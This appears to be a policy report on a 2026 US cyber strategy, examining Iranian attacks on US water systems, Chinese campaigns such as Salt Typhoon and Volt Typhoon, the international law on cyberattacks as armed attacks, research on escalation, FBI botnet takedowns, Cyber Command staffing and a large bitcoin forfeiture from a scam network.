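- **Californian water utilities (June).** Handala published screenshots of dashboards and billing data, and called the breach retaliation for American airstrikes on reservoirs in southern Iran. No utility confirmed it, according to Kanchwala, in *Iran-Linked Hackers Claim Breach of California Water Systems*.
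- **Water and wastewater plants (26 to 28 July).** Hackers disrupted equipment in at least seven states.
- **Energy and telecommunications (August).** Sources told NBC News that Iran had tried and failed to disrupt automated systems in both industries, according to MundoNow's *Iran Cyberattack Attempts Target U.S. Energy and Telecom Systems* (2026).
- **Tankers (reported in November).** Two energy tankers bound for Texas suffered network breaches in the Atlantic. NDTV's *Iran Dials Up Cyber Attack Pressure, Targets Supermarkets, Water Systems*, citing The Wall Street Journal, describes the Iranian link as a suspicion.

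The July attacks reached the most places. They went through programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that start pumps, open valves and dose chemicals. Utilities often connect these devices to the internet, commonly through a cellular modem, so operators can check a distant pump or water tower without driving to it. If the connection isn't properly protected, a stranger can use it too.

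The government had already warned utilities about this method. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), by the FBI and six other agencies, described hackers who had been disrupting controllers in local government, water and energy since at least March. The hackers connected to the controllers with the manufacturers' own programming software, copied the file that determines what a controller does, and altered or deleted parts of it. They also changed the readings on operators' screens. At one site, the altered file overrode instructions that kept the equipment within safe limits. Some changes disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, so a system could become dangerous without anyone noticing.

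The agencies first published this advisory on 7 April and updated it on 22 July. Four days later, the first Minnesota towns began to have trouble. In Braham, a town of about 1,700 people, an operator found that the pump at the treatment plant had stopped, according to NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026). The town drew on a storage tank while workers took manual control and restored the flow within a couple of hours. Maple Plain briefly declared a state of emergency. In Clayton County, Georgia, a pump station failed overnight and officials told residents to boil their water.

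Counts of the damage differ because they measure different things. The FBI confirmed attacks in at least seven states, while sources told CBS News that at least twelve were affected (*At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*). CISA found that hackers had targeted more than 100 exposed systems, as quoted in CPO Magazine's *CISA*, though not all of those systems necessarily failed. A CSIS count based largely on press reports lists 55 attacks in nine states, 36 of them in Minnesota. Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran's Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026) reproduces that count by state. CSIS graded the severity of every attack as low or medium-low except the one in Georgia, graded medium, in which the attackers locked out operators and caused a drop in pressure that raised the risk of contamination.

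Iran is the likely culprit, but the public attribution is incomplete. The seven agencies' advisory attributes the wider campaign against controllers to an Iranian-affiliated group and notes its similarity to earlier attacks by CyberAv3ngers, which the agencies tie to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The advisory does not extend this finding to the July attacks, and GZERO Media (2026) reported on 13 August that no US agency had formally blamed Iran for them. Sources also conflict on whether CyberAv3ngers claimed responsibility. NPR reported on 12 August that the group had not, while Nikita Shah of CSIS wrote in *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* that it had. A claim would prove little, since Iranian hackers exaggerate their successes.

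Experts also interpreted the July attacks differently. Rob Lee, head of the industrial security company Dragos, told NPR that he could not recall attacks affecting operations at so many targets at once. Shah saw more opportunism than escalation, because the hackers had exploited default passwords and other basic weaknesses, and some of their access dated from January 2025. Both can be right, since simple methods can work against many targets. In November, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Congress that Iranian attacks had historically been localized and done minimal damage to poorly protected facilities (Report, *US warns of increased Iranian cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*, 2026). Officials at the same hearing ruled out an Iranian role in that month's banking and air travel outages (Hindustan Times, *Iran-linked cyberattacks have targeted US energy, water and financial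 systems*).

### What the United States did in return

The clearest public response to a particular attack came eight days after the one on Stryker, when the Justice Department seized four web domains that it said Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security was using for hacking and psychological operations. Handala had used one of them to boast about the Stryker attack. The group's website was running again the next day, according to CP24's *Iran-linked hackers restore website after U.S. seizes domains* (2026). The seizure did not stop the group from operating, but it may have reduced Handala's audience, and the court papers set out the evidence connecting the group to the Iranian state.

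The response to the water attacks was more hesitant. Trump blamed state officials' "incompetence" and said Iran had more serious problems to deal with. Shah thought the hesitation might be deliberate, because accusing Iran of attacking American towns would put Trump under pressure to punish it while negotiations were under way. She expected the United States to retaliate privately with its own cyber operations. It may have, but no official has said so publicly.

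On 18 August, prosecutors announced charges against 17 members of the Mabna Institute, an Iranian organization that they say worked partly for the Revolutionary Guard. Higher Ed Dive's *DOJ charges 17 in Iran-backed hacking campaign against US colleges, others* reports that the alleged hacking began in 2013 and reached 144 American universities. Nine of the 17 had already faced charges in 2018. Prosecutors had not charged anyone over the water attacks.

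Although the strategy promises physical responses to hacking, the US government has not publicly described any strike on Iran in 2026 as one. American aircraft bombed Iran on 29 July, just after the outages in Minnesota, but US Central Command said it was answering a ballistic missile attack on American forces the day before, according to *U.S. Strikes Iranian Revolutionary Guard Targets Following Missile Assault* (Valdez, 2026). When American strikes resumed around the start of September after a lull, Washington cited attempted attacks on shipping and troops.

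The strategy's warning did not stop Iran from attacking. By March Iran had lost its supreme leader and much else, so it had less reason to hold back from small attacks on pumps and company networks. The threat may still have discouraged deadlier attacks, but Iran may also have lacked the skill for them. Iran was also trying to deter the United States. *Iran warns of hacks and global internet cuts if US strikes resume* (Combs, 2026) reports that Iran threatened in August to use hacking if the bombing started again.

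Even so, Jason Bilnoski of the FBI said in September that the policy was to instill fear in anyone contemplating a cyberattack, according to *FBI working with private sector and US allies to respond* (Combs, 2026). The FBI then clarified that he was not referring to Iran and the water plants.

### Responses from indictments to military force

The White House writes in the strategy, "We will not confine our responses to the 'cyber' realm." The strategy does not explain which response would follow which attack. The government can choose among measures that differ in how much they harm the other side and how much legal justification they need.

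An indictment is the mildest of these responses. It names the hackers and makes it risky for them to travel to any country that might extradite them. In 2016 the United States charged seven Iranians over attacks on American banks. It also charged one of them over an intrusion into the controls of a small dam in New York State. Iran does not extradite its hackers, so such charges rarely lead to a trial and are slow to have an effect. In the Mabna case, for example, the State Department is still offering up to $10 million for information on where five of the defendants are.

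Sanctions freeze the property of listed people and organizations and forbid Americans to do business with them. In September 2022 the Treasury sanctioned Iran's intelligence ministry and its minister after a cyberattack on the government of Albania. Albania broke off diplomatic relations with Iran over the same attack. Further sanctions have limited effect on Iran because it is already under so many.

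The executive order on cybercrime that accompanied the strategy provides for trade penalties against countries that harbor cybercriminals. These penalties affect a whole economy, and Ferren, in *Trump's Cyber Strategy Falls Short on China, Iran*, considers them the kind of leverage that might change a state's behavior where hacking back, charging its officers and sanctioning individuals have fallen short. They are better suited to countries that sell a great deal to Americans than to Iran, because the United States buys almost nothing from Iran and so has little trade to withhold.

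In international law, countermeasures are acts that would normally be illegal, such as disrupting another state's computers, but that a state may commit because the other state broke the law first. They must aim to make the offender stop or repair the damage. They must also be proportionate, must not involve force, and must end when the violation does. If Iranian officers were altering controllers in Minnesota, for example, the United States could disable the servers they worked from until they stopped. Sanctions and indictments generally do not need this justification, because a state may usually refuse to trade with foreigners, or prosecute them for crimes against its people, without breaking any duty to their government.

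Military force is the most severe response and the hardest to justify.

### When a cyberattack counts as an armed attack

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other. Article 51 preserves their right to defend themselves "if an armed attack occurs". The Charter, which dates from 1945, does not define "force" or "armed attack" or specify how they apply to computers. The International Court of Justice held in Nicaragua v. United States (1986) that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks, and that "scale and effects" distinguish them from lesser incidents. On this view, a state that suffers an illegal use of force may still have no right to respond with force.

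The United States disagrees with the court about this gap. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, said in a 2012 speech at Cyber Command that any illegal use of force can trigger the right of self-defense. He said cyber operations that directly cause death, injury or significant destruction would probably count as uses of force, and gave the examples of a cyberattack that caused a nuclear meltdown, opened a dam above a populated area, or crashed aircraft by interfering with air traffic control.

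Both approaches start by comparing a cyberattack's effects with those of a physical attack. Assuming the Iranian government was responsible, stopping the pump in Braham falls below the threshold for a use of force. The town lost normal service for a couple of hours, drew on stored water, and reported no injuries or contamination. A foreign agent who sneaked into the plant and switched off the pump by hand would have caused much the same disruption. That would have broken American law and probably violated American sovereignty, but few lawyers would call it a use of force. The United States could bring charges, impose sanctions or take countermeasures, but the incident alone would not legally justify bombing Iran.

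If hackers entered a large city's water treatment plant, overrode the limits on chlorine and silenced the alarms, and dozens of people died before the staff noticed, this would very likely be an armed attack under either the American position or the court's. The deaths would be the same as if an agent had poured poison into the reservoir. Operators have told NPR that it might be difficult to poison water remotely, but according to CSIS, hackers tried to raise chlorine levels in Israel's water in April 2020, and the FBI has already found Iranian-affiliated hackers disabling safety functions in the United States.

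Even then, the president could lawfully use force only if evidence connected the hackers to the Iranian state, and only if the force was necessary to stop or prevent further attacks and proportionate to that aim. He could not destroy a city's power supply in revenge, for example, though destroying the unit's operations center might meet these conditions.

The Stryker attack is harder to classify. Wiping computers doesn't destroy buildings, but a patient could die if it forces an ambulance to go to a more distant hospital. Lawyers would have to decide whether such a death follows closely enough from the hacking to count as its effect. Governments also disagree about purely economic harm. France said in 2019 that a cyberattack causing considerable economic damage could qualify as an armed attack.

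The threshold matters most in peacetime, when a cyberattack might be the only reason for using force. The United States and Iran were already fighting in July 2026, and each side claimed grounds for its attacks that were unrelated to the hacking of water pumps. Once a war has begun, international humanitarian law governs the choice of targets. An Iranian military hacking unit could be a legitimate target even if it had never caused a death. A municipal water plant is normally off limits to both sides, whether they use cyberattacks or bombs.

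### An old policy with few precedents

The United States had threatened physical responses to cyberattacks before the 2018 strategy. In its *International Strategy for Cyberspace* of May 2011, the Obama administration promised to "respond to hostile acts in cyberspace as we would to any other threat" and reserved the right to use diplomatic, informational, military and economic means. That same month, an unnamed military official told The Wall Street Journal that a country that shut down the American power grid might get a missile down one of its smokestacks.

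In the 2011 document, the administration also promised to exhaust other options before using military force whenever it could, and to act consistently with international law. The 2026 sentence keeps the threat but drops both commitments. International law binds the United States whether or not a strategy mentions it, but an opponent could learn more from the 2011 text about what would provoke an American strike.

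Military strikes on hackers are rare. In August 2015 an American drone killed Junaid Hussain, a British hacker for the Islamic State, in the Syrian city of Raqqa. The Pentagon held him responsible for publishing personal details of about 1,300 American military and government employees, and also for recruiting sympathizers to carry out attacks in the West, so hacking was one reason for killing him but perhaps not the main one.

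Israel's bombing of a building in Gaza in May 2019 came closer to a direct response. The Israeli military said the building housed Hamas's cyber operatives and that it had stopped their cyberattack before the strike. Israel and Hamas were exchanging heavy fire that weekend, and the building was one of hundreds of targets. In both cases, the government that used force was already fighting the hackers' organization, which was not a state, so neither is much help in predicting what would happen if a government at peace bombed another country because of a cyberattack.

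Iran itself provides an example of the reverse. After it shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, the United States used a cyber operation as a less dangerous alternative to bombing. Trump called off an airstrike at the last minute, and Cyber Command instead attacked a computer system that the Revolutionary Guard had used to plan attacks on oil tankers.

### Do cyberattacks lead to wider conflict?

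A government that promises to respond to hackers with force needs to know how often such exchanges escalate. Researchers have studied this using records of past incidents, surveys and wargames, and most have found less escalation than policymakers feared.

In *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict between Rival Antagonists, 2001–11* (2014), Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness collected publicly known cyber incidents between rival states. They found cyber conflict in only 20 of 126 active rivalries, and most incidents were minor. *Cyber Strategy* (2018), which they wrote with Benjamin Jensen, examined 192 operations from 2000 to 2014. Only 11, under 6 percent, won a concession from the target, which suggests that hacking alone rarely changes an adversary's behavior. Such data omit secret operations, however, and may show little escalation partly because governments avoid the attacks most likely to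 start a war.

In *Invisible Digital Front* (2019), Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov compared the timing of more than 1,800 wartime cyberattacks in Ukraine between 2014 and 2016 with that of about 26,000 acts of physical violence. They found that the cyberattacks had little or no effect on the fighting, and that hackers struggled even to respond to events on the battlefield.

Public opinion also seems to restrain retaliation. *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains*, by Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider (2019), found that Americans given hypothetical scenarios were less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack than after a conventional or nuclear attack that caused similar damage. This restraint probably weakens when a cyberattack kills people. *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and colleagues (2022),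 tested simulated news reports on 1,848 people in the United States, Britain and Israel. Reports of deadly cyberattacks sharply increased support for retaliation, while reports of nonlethal ones had a far weaker effect.

In wargames, people with relevant experience make the decisions. *Cyber and Crisis Escalation* (Schneider, 2017) reviewed American games from 2011 to 2016 and found that players hesitated to launch cyberattacks for fear of escalation, but also hesitated to retaliate against them. Schneider later ran a larger experiment with Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), in which 580 players handled a crisis between nuclear-armed states. The experiment varied whether a team could hack the enemy's nuclear command system and whether its own was vulnerable. Fear of being hacked did not push teams into using nuclear weapons first. Confidence in their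 own hacking tools was more dangerous, because it encouraged more aggressive campaigns against the enemy's forces. The White House has most reason to worry about this last finding, because it boasts in the strategy that American cyber operators are "the best in the world".

In *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023), Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan offer an explanation for the general pattern. They argue that cyber operations take long preparation, usually have limited effects, and leave governments room to ignore or deny them. Leaders may therefore lack the access to a target that they need to retaliate quickly, and they can treat an attack as a nuisance if they want to avoid a war.

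Most of this research predates 2026, and almost none of it concerns an open war between the United States and a country able to disrupt American towns. Opponents have a reason to keep their attacks small in peacetime, but a government under bombardment has much less to lose. Its enemy can also strike back within hours using forces already in place.

So far the Iranian case mostly fits the earlier findings. The hackers' attacks caused limited damage, Trump played down the worst wave of them, and the government tied its later strikes to missiles and shipping. But the surge in hacking came after the war began, so the case provides little evidence about whether a cyberattack could start a war. Restraint is also hard to detect when the United States was already bombing the country it suspected. And the hackers caused no mass casualties, which the surveys suggest would end the American public's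 patience.

The war has damaged Iran's communications and scattered its leadership, and Shah also thinks middle-ranking operators may have attacked the water plants without orders. She cites this possibility, which the research barely covers, as a reason not to treat the attacks as a deliberate escalation by Tehran. Operators acting without orders also make a serious accident more likely. They could disable the wrong safety system, and Iran's leaders might be unable to stop them or to convince Washington that Tehran had not ordered the attack.

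## China: whether offense can stop a capable state

China is at peace with the United States, sells it a great deal, and has hackers skilled enough for Ferren to call the country a peer competitor in cyberspace. Iran's hackers, by contrast, reached American water plants through default passwords while American aircraft were bombing their country.

American officials knew of two large Chinese hacking campaigns, Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon, well before the White House published its strategy. Each name refers to both the campaign and the hackers behind it. Salt Typhoon spies through telephone networks. Volt Typhoon does pre-positioning, which means gaining hidden access to a system now to disrupt it later, for example in a war.

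### Salt Typhoon

According to Fattahi's *Trump's Cyber Strategy* (2026), Salt Typhoon broke into at least nine American telecommunications companies and reached targets in more than 80 countries. Fattahi attributes it to China's Ministry of State Security, a civilian intelligence agency. Reuters' *US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon* lists Verizon, AT&T, T-Mobile and Lumen among the targets. US officials say the hackers took audio from intercepted calls and large numbers of call records. Silent Push's *Salt Typhoon and UNC4841* reports that they could reach the records of more than a million American mobile users.

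Call records show who called whom and when. Even without the content of the calls, that is enough to map a politician's contacts or identify a journalist's source. The hackers also got into the systems that telephone companies use to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. Those systems could have shown Beijing which of its agents the FBI was listening to.

The hackers exploited unpatched routers and accounts with weak access controls, which did not require exotic tools. Once inside a carrier's router, an intruder can copy passing traffic and move on to other networks that trust the carrier. Consultants warned CISA in June 2022 that American networks had "major structural vulnerabilities" and that foreign attackers could exploit the connections between carriers. CISA withheld their report from the public for four years.

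FBI officials still considered Salt Typhoon an active threat in February 2026, and outside experts doubted that the companies had fully removed it from their networks. In August, a bipartisan House report found that three Chinese state carriers had kept equipment and network links in the United States after regulators pushed them out of the market, and it tied this infrastructure to Salt Typhoon (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese carriers never left US networks, House report says*).

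Salt Typhoon may have shifted its attention to Latin America, however. The security company ESET found that about 90 percent of the group's recent activity was there, according to TechRadar's *China's Salt Typhoon spotted probing Latin American government*. ESET suspects that Beijing wants to know how governments in the region are reacting to pressure from Trump. It does not think American pressure on China drove the hackers away.

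### Volt Typhoon

CISA publicly warned about Volt Typhoon in May 2023. In *A Widening Chinese Challenge in Cyberspace* (Statecraft & Strategy, 2026), Amy McAuliffe and James Mulvenon expect historians to remember that warning as the moment the US government sounded the alarm about a mature Chinese cyber threat.

The choice of victims alarmed officials most, because a small utility holds few secrets worth stealing. The industrial security company Dragos found that the hackers had spent more than 300 days inside the network of the electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, and collected information on operating procedures and the layout of the grid. American agencies said in February 2024 that the group had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years.

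McLaughlin (2026) reports in *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers* that officials fear the hackers could cut off electricity or block access to ports, either to cause panic or to slow the American military in a crisis. The most likely crisis is a war over Taiwan. China publicly denies involvement. But The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had made ambiguous remarks at a private meeting in Geneva, which the American delegation took as an admission and a warning about US support for Taiwan. If the delegation was right, Volt Typhoon is itself an attempt to deter Washington.

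At first the group avoided detection mainly by using stolen passwords and the administrative tools already on its victims' computers, which left little malware to find. In October 2026 Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of Lumen, described a more elaborate method that it calls Silent Train. An operator connects from a rented server outside the United States through hijacked devices in other countries and then through one in the United States, so the victim sees what looks like an ordinary domestic connection. Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (2026) reports that as many as six relays separated the operator from the victim. Kapko's *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (2026) reports that the hackers could assemble a new chain in under two minutes, used it for about four hours on average,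 and then cleaned up after themselves.

Through these chains, Volt Typhoon attacked the software that companies use to manage many devices at once. The group had at least four zero-days, flaws that the software's makers did not yet know about. An intruder who controls the management software does not have to break into each machine separately, so defenders have less to notice.

Black Lotus Labs has notified hundreds of victims, including water and energy companies, railways, telecommunications providers, defense contractors and government bodies. The hackers' most frequent targets were in Hawaii, California and Texas, states with bases and supply networks that support American forces in the Pacific. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites sources who say the activity has also affected Energy Department facilities and utilities.

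Most of this information comes from one company, which sells security services and sees only part of the internet's traffic. Michael Horka, the lead researcher, warned against treating the findings as complete. Many of the victims would also interest an ordinary spy, and no public evidence shows that Volt Typhoon has sabotaged anything. The case for pre-positioning depends on the pattern of targets, especially the small utilities among them.

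### Why the White House left China out

The strategy mentions neither campaign. Ferren finds this particularly striking because the intelligence agencies' 2025 annual assessment called China the "most active and persistent cyber threat" to American networks.

Trade is the most common explanation. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Washington had halted plans to sanction the Ministry of State Security over Salt Typhoon to avoid upsetting the trade truce that Trump and Xi Jinping had reached that autumn. In January 2025, the Biden administration had sanctioned a Sichuan company over the same campaign, but sanctioning the ministry would have been a considerable step up. Ferren thinks the pause weakens confidence that the administration will impose such penalties when they conflict with its other priorities.

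The strategy also leaves out Russia and North Korea, which trade with China cannot explain. The administration may prefer to define its targets by what they do, as Cairncross did in his talk after the release. Ferren also allows that detailed descriptions of threats may belong in the annual report that the national cyber director must submit to Congress. The administration does not appear to have filed one.

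The government has also spoken out about China elsewhere. In late summer 2026, the Justice Department announced that it had disabled the tools of a Chinese hacking contractor. Xi was due to visit Washington that September, as Columbia Gorge News noted. In October, John Eisenberg, the assistant attorney general for national security, said the United States would not let China or its proxies operate "with impunity in cyberspace", according to the Justice Department (2026). Diplomacy apparently stopped the sanctions most likely to anger Beijing, but prosecutors have still accused China and seized its contractors' websites.

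### Three ideas about what works

The administration believes that China hacks so much because it has faced so few consequences, and that it will hack less once the United States punishes it with every tool available. Frank Cilluffo, who complained that the country had failed for too long to deter its enemies, supports the strategy for this reason. The aim is older than the administration suggests. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy traces it to Obama's 2015 deterrence strategy, which sought to "increase the costs and consequences" for adversaries, and to Biden's 2023 strategy. Supporters of punishment can answer that neither president did enough to test it.

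Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett, whose ideas shaped Cyber Command's 2018 doctrine, think deterrence is the wrong model for cyberspace. In *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022), they argue that it suits nuclear weapons because a government can tell whether it has worked, as no country has used one in war since 1945. But networks connect rivals all the time and new flaws keep appearing in them, so a state can always take something valuable without starting a war. A government that waits for an attack before deciding on a punishment leaves the initiative to its opponent. In their view, it should instead keep finding flaws before its opponents do, closing its own and exploiting theirs, and keep opponents busy defending themselves. This approach could succeed against China by reducing what it gains, even if China does not become afraid.

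Ferren doubts that either kind of offense will substantially reduce the threat from a state as capable as China, because Beijing values the access highly and has the people and money to replace what it loses. He would put more effort into American defenses, including new security requirements for industries that perform badly, because companies underinvest in security when the harm from a breach falls on customers and the public. Nick Andersen, the acting head of CISA, seems to share at least Ferren's pessimism. In *Major critical infrastructure disruptions are inevitable, acting CISA chief says*, Geller (2026) reports that the government has shifted in recent years from preventing attacks toward resilience, the ability to keep working through an attack and recover quickly.

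The strategy's first pillar combines punishing adversaries with constantly contesting them, as Lonergan pointed out for RUSI. China's conduct therefore has to be judged both by how much its hackers attempt and by what they gain and lose from each intrusion.

Threats could do more to restrain Volt Typhoon than Salt Typhoon. Fattahi points out that Salt Typhoon gives Beijing useful intelligence every day, and that all major powers spy, so a threat would have to outweigh a large and constant benefit. Volt Typhoon's access is of little use until China activates it. A credible threat could persuade China not to use that access, even if the hackers never left. Such a success would be hard to detect, since the absence of sabotage during peacetime might only mean that China has had no reason to attack.

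### What the botnet takedowns achieved

The best public evidence on disruption comes from court-authorized operations against botnets, networks of hijacked devices that Chinese groups use to scan for victims and disguise their traffic. With a warrant, the FBI can take over a botnet's control servers and command the hijacked devices to delete the malware. It can also seize an internet domain written into the hackers' software. When the software next contacts that domain to log in or receive instructions, it reaches the FBI and stops working.

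In December 2023 the FBI removed the KV botnet, which Volt Typhoon was using, from hundreds of American routers. Many were so old that their manufacturers no longer fixed their flaws, so hackers could infect them again. *KV-botnet*, by Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, found that one cluster, JDY, went silent for only about fifteen days after Lumen published its research that month. JDY has since more than doubled in size, according to *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* (Uren, 2026). Volt Typhoon set up new servers soon after the takedown, but researchers saw no traffic on them until September 2024, according to Axios' *China's Volt Typhoon shows signs of returning* (2024). The takedown may therefore have hampered this part of the group's network for some months. But the group had already begun building Silent Train, and came to rely on it more.

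A second operation, in September 2024, removed malware from more than 200,000 devices worldwide. The Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet* attributes the network to hackers at Integrity Technology Group, a Beijing company behind a campaign known as Flax Typhoon. The hackers tried to stop the FBI's operation but failed. The Treasury sanctioned the company in January 2025, according to iTnews' *ASD joins seven-nation alert as US seizes Chinese hacking firm's tools*. Neither the takedown nor the sanctions stopped the company's hackers, who were operating a phishing tool called FishHub in March 2026, according to Help Net Security's *FBI disrupts Flax Typhoon hacking tools used in global cyberattacks* (2026). The FBI seized the domains behind FishHub and a vulnerability scanner in October.

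The late-summer operation of 2026 hit a supplier, a Nanjing company that ran two platforms, QScan and QTRouter, for customers including the Ministry of State Security and the Chinese military. The Record's *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools* lists the Federal Reserve, the Justice Department, NASA and the Senate among the targets. The operation seized domains that were written into both platforms, so both stopped working. Lumen's Black Lotus Labs calls such a company a "quartermaster" and argues that removing one weakens several hacking campaigns at once. This is a good reason to go after suppliers, but the research also shows how one could return. The Nanjing company hijacked some of its relays but got others by subscribing to a commercial service that helps Chinese internet users get around censorship, and anyone can buy a new subscription.

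These operations fit persistent engagement better than they fit deterrence. The hackers kept operating but had to replace infrastructure, and Volt Typhoon now puts considerable effort into concealment. That also makes the group harder for the United States to disrupt. The FBI could find the KV botnet and clean the devices in it, but Silent Train has almost no permanent parts. "There isn't one network to take down," Horka told Kapko. Disrupting one set of tools may have pushed the group toward tools that are harder to detect, although it was already moving that way.

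Takedowns also leave the hackers' access to their victims largely untouched. If Volt Typhoon has a power company's passwords, destroying the group's relays cuts off only one route into the company, and the group can return by another. Only someone working inside the company's network can find the intruder, replace the passwords and fix the flaw. This seriously limits offense against Volt Typhoon, because the danger comes from access the group already has.

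### What is known about defend forward

Much less is known about the military's operations, because most are secret. Cyber Command cut off internet access at the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda operation, around the midterm elections of November 2018. In autumn 2020 it disrupted TrickBot, a botnet that criminals used to spread ransomware, but the criminals were operating again within weeks. Cyber Command also sends teams to allied countries, at their invitation, to search local networks for hackers and publish the malware they find. These visits help defenders directly, even if they don't deter attackers.

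Jason Healey, a scholar and former White House official, argued in *The Implications of Persistent (and Permanent) Engagement in Cyberspace* (2019) that constant contact could calm a rivalry or inflame it, and that the government needed a way to tell which was happening. In *Rough-and-Ready* (2019), he and Neil Jenkins proposed comparing the number and severity of an opponent's attacks before and after a policy change. The government has not published such a comparison for China, and one would be hard to make because Chinese operations are discovered so late. Integrity Technology Group's botnet had been growing for more than four years when the FBI took it down, and the Nanjing group had been working since at least 2018. A fall in known attacks could mean that China had been deterred or that its hackers had become better at hiding.

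Coercion has partly worked against China once. In 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for stealing companies' secrets, and in 2015 it prepared sanctions over such thefts shortly before Xi was due to visit Washington. Xi then promised China would not steal trade secrets for its companies' benefit. The security company FireEye found that Chinese intrusions had fallen sharply by 2016, but it dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, before the promise, and thought Xi's reorganization of the military had contributed. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

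The episode partly supports Cilluffo's side, since the threat of sanctions probably helped produce the promise. But the demand was narrow, the threat was economic, and China kept the right to spy on governments. In 2025 the administration shelved sanctions similar to the ones that had worked best before.

### China's conduct since March 2026

China has shown little sign of changing course since the strategy came out. In April CISA and its counterparts in Britain, Germany, Japan and other countries warned that Volt Typhoon, Flax Typhoon and similar groups were hiding behind hijacked devices, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026). The Nanjing group's campaign against federal bodies continued until an attack on the Senate some time in 2026. In Semafor's *China intensifies hacking campaign*, Nikita Shah called the campaign "classic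 espionage" because it was long and involved data theft. In October Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said Chinese hackers "continue to position themselves" in critical infrastructure, including the systems that control physical equipment, so that they can disrupt it when they choose (Greig, 2026, *International coalition seizes tools used by cyber firm behind Flax Typhoon*).

This is evidence against the claim that the successes in Venezuela and Iran put adversaries on notice. It is weaker evidence against punishment in general, because the United States has punished China so little. Its public measures in 2026 were domain seizures and accusations, and it has acknowledged no military cyber operation against either group. It may have carried out secret operations, but if so, they have not stopped the intrusions that researchers can see.

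For Salt Typhoon, Ferren's emphasis on defense looks right. Patched routers and better access controls would have made the hackers' work much harder without requiring any foreign government's cooperation. The administration has instead rescinded security rules for telecommunications companies. Volt Typhoon is harder to keep out, because even a careful utility cannot patch a flaw that the manufacturer has not discovered. A utility can still limit the damage by separating its pumps and breakers from its office network, keeping its logs long enough to spot an intruder, and practicing running by hand. Offensive operations may give utilities more time to take these measures, but cannot substitute for them.

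### Money, people and leadership

Even if constant pressure on China is the right policy, the United States needs enough skilled people to sustain it, and they are harder to secure than money. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget law that Trump signed in July 2025, provides $1 billion for offensive cyber operations but does not describe them. Congress placed the sum in a section on Indo-Pacific Command, which would fight any war over Taiwan. This was a clearer hint about China than the White House gave in its strategy. The Pentagon has until September 2029 to commit the money, or less than $250 million a year if spread evenly.

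Cyber Command also wants to automate more of its work. Its budget request for AI in cyber operations rose from $5 million for fiscal 2026 to $138 million for fiscal 2027, according to *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (Matishak, 2026).

Trained operators are scarcer. The Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps recruit and train most of Cyber Command's forces under their own rules, assign them to the command, and often move them to other jobs just as they become useful. Lonergan and Mark Montgomery interviewed more than 75 current and former officers for *United States Cyber Force* (2024), concluded that this arrangement was failing, and called for a separate military service. Ferren notes that the command was struggling to staff its existing missions before the strategy added to them.

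It had also gone nearly a year without a confirmed leader. Trump dismissed General Timothy Haugh in April 2025, and the Senate did not confirm his successor, General Rudd, until March 2026. Rudd made his career in special operations and had no direct cyber experience, which worries Ferren. But he had been deputy commander of Indo-Pacific Command, so he knows the region and the war plans that Volt Typhoon threatens.

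The Pentagon is responding to the shortage with a reorganization called Cybercom 2.0. Asianet Newsable's *Cybercom 2.0* reports that the Pentagon announced a new model for building cyber forces in November 2025, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promoted the plan in an August 2026 video as the command's largest transformation in more than 16 years. Hegseth promised to replace "one-size-fits-all career paths" with a system that rewards technical skill. Fair Observer's *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability* lists three new bodies, one to manage talent, one to provide advanced training and one to develop new ways of fighting. It also quotes Katie Sutton, the Pentagon's cyber policy chief, who called the existing model too slow and fragmented to "counter threats like Volt Typhoon".

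The plan does not create the separate service that Lonergan and Montgomery wanted, so Cyber Command will still depend on the other services for recruits. Specialized careers could keep good operators in their jobs longer, which is important against groups that spend years inside a network. But the new organizations must first train those operators, and much of the $1 billion may be spent before the operators are ready.

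## Scam networks: the $15 billion seizure and the order on cybercrime

In the strategy, the White House counts the seizure of $15 billion from online scammers among the successes of American cyber operators. The money was bitcoin that prosecutors link to Chen Zhi, founder of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group. Criminals should be easier to discourage than Chinese spies because they work for profit, which the government can take away. On the day the strategy came out, Trump signed Executive Order 14390, which directs agencies to go after more of these networks and look for ways to repay their victims.

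### Chen Zhi and the scam compounds

On 14 October 2025, federal prosecutors in Brooklyn unsealed an indictment charging Chen with conspiring to commit wire fraud and launder money. They also filed for civil forfeiture of about 127,271 bitcoin, asking a court to transfer the coins to the government as the proceeds of crime. A civil forfeiture case targets the property itself, so it can succeed without a conviction. This was the largest forfeiture action in the U.S. Department of Justice's history, according to the department's *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced Labor Scam Compounds*. Chen denies the charges.

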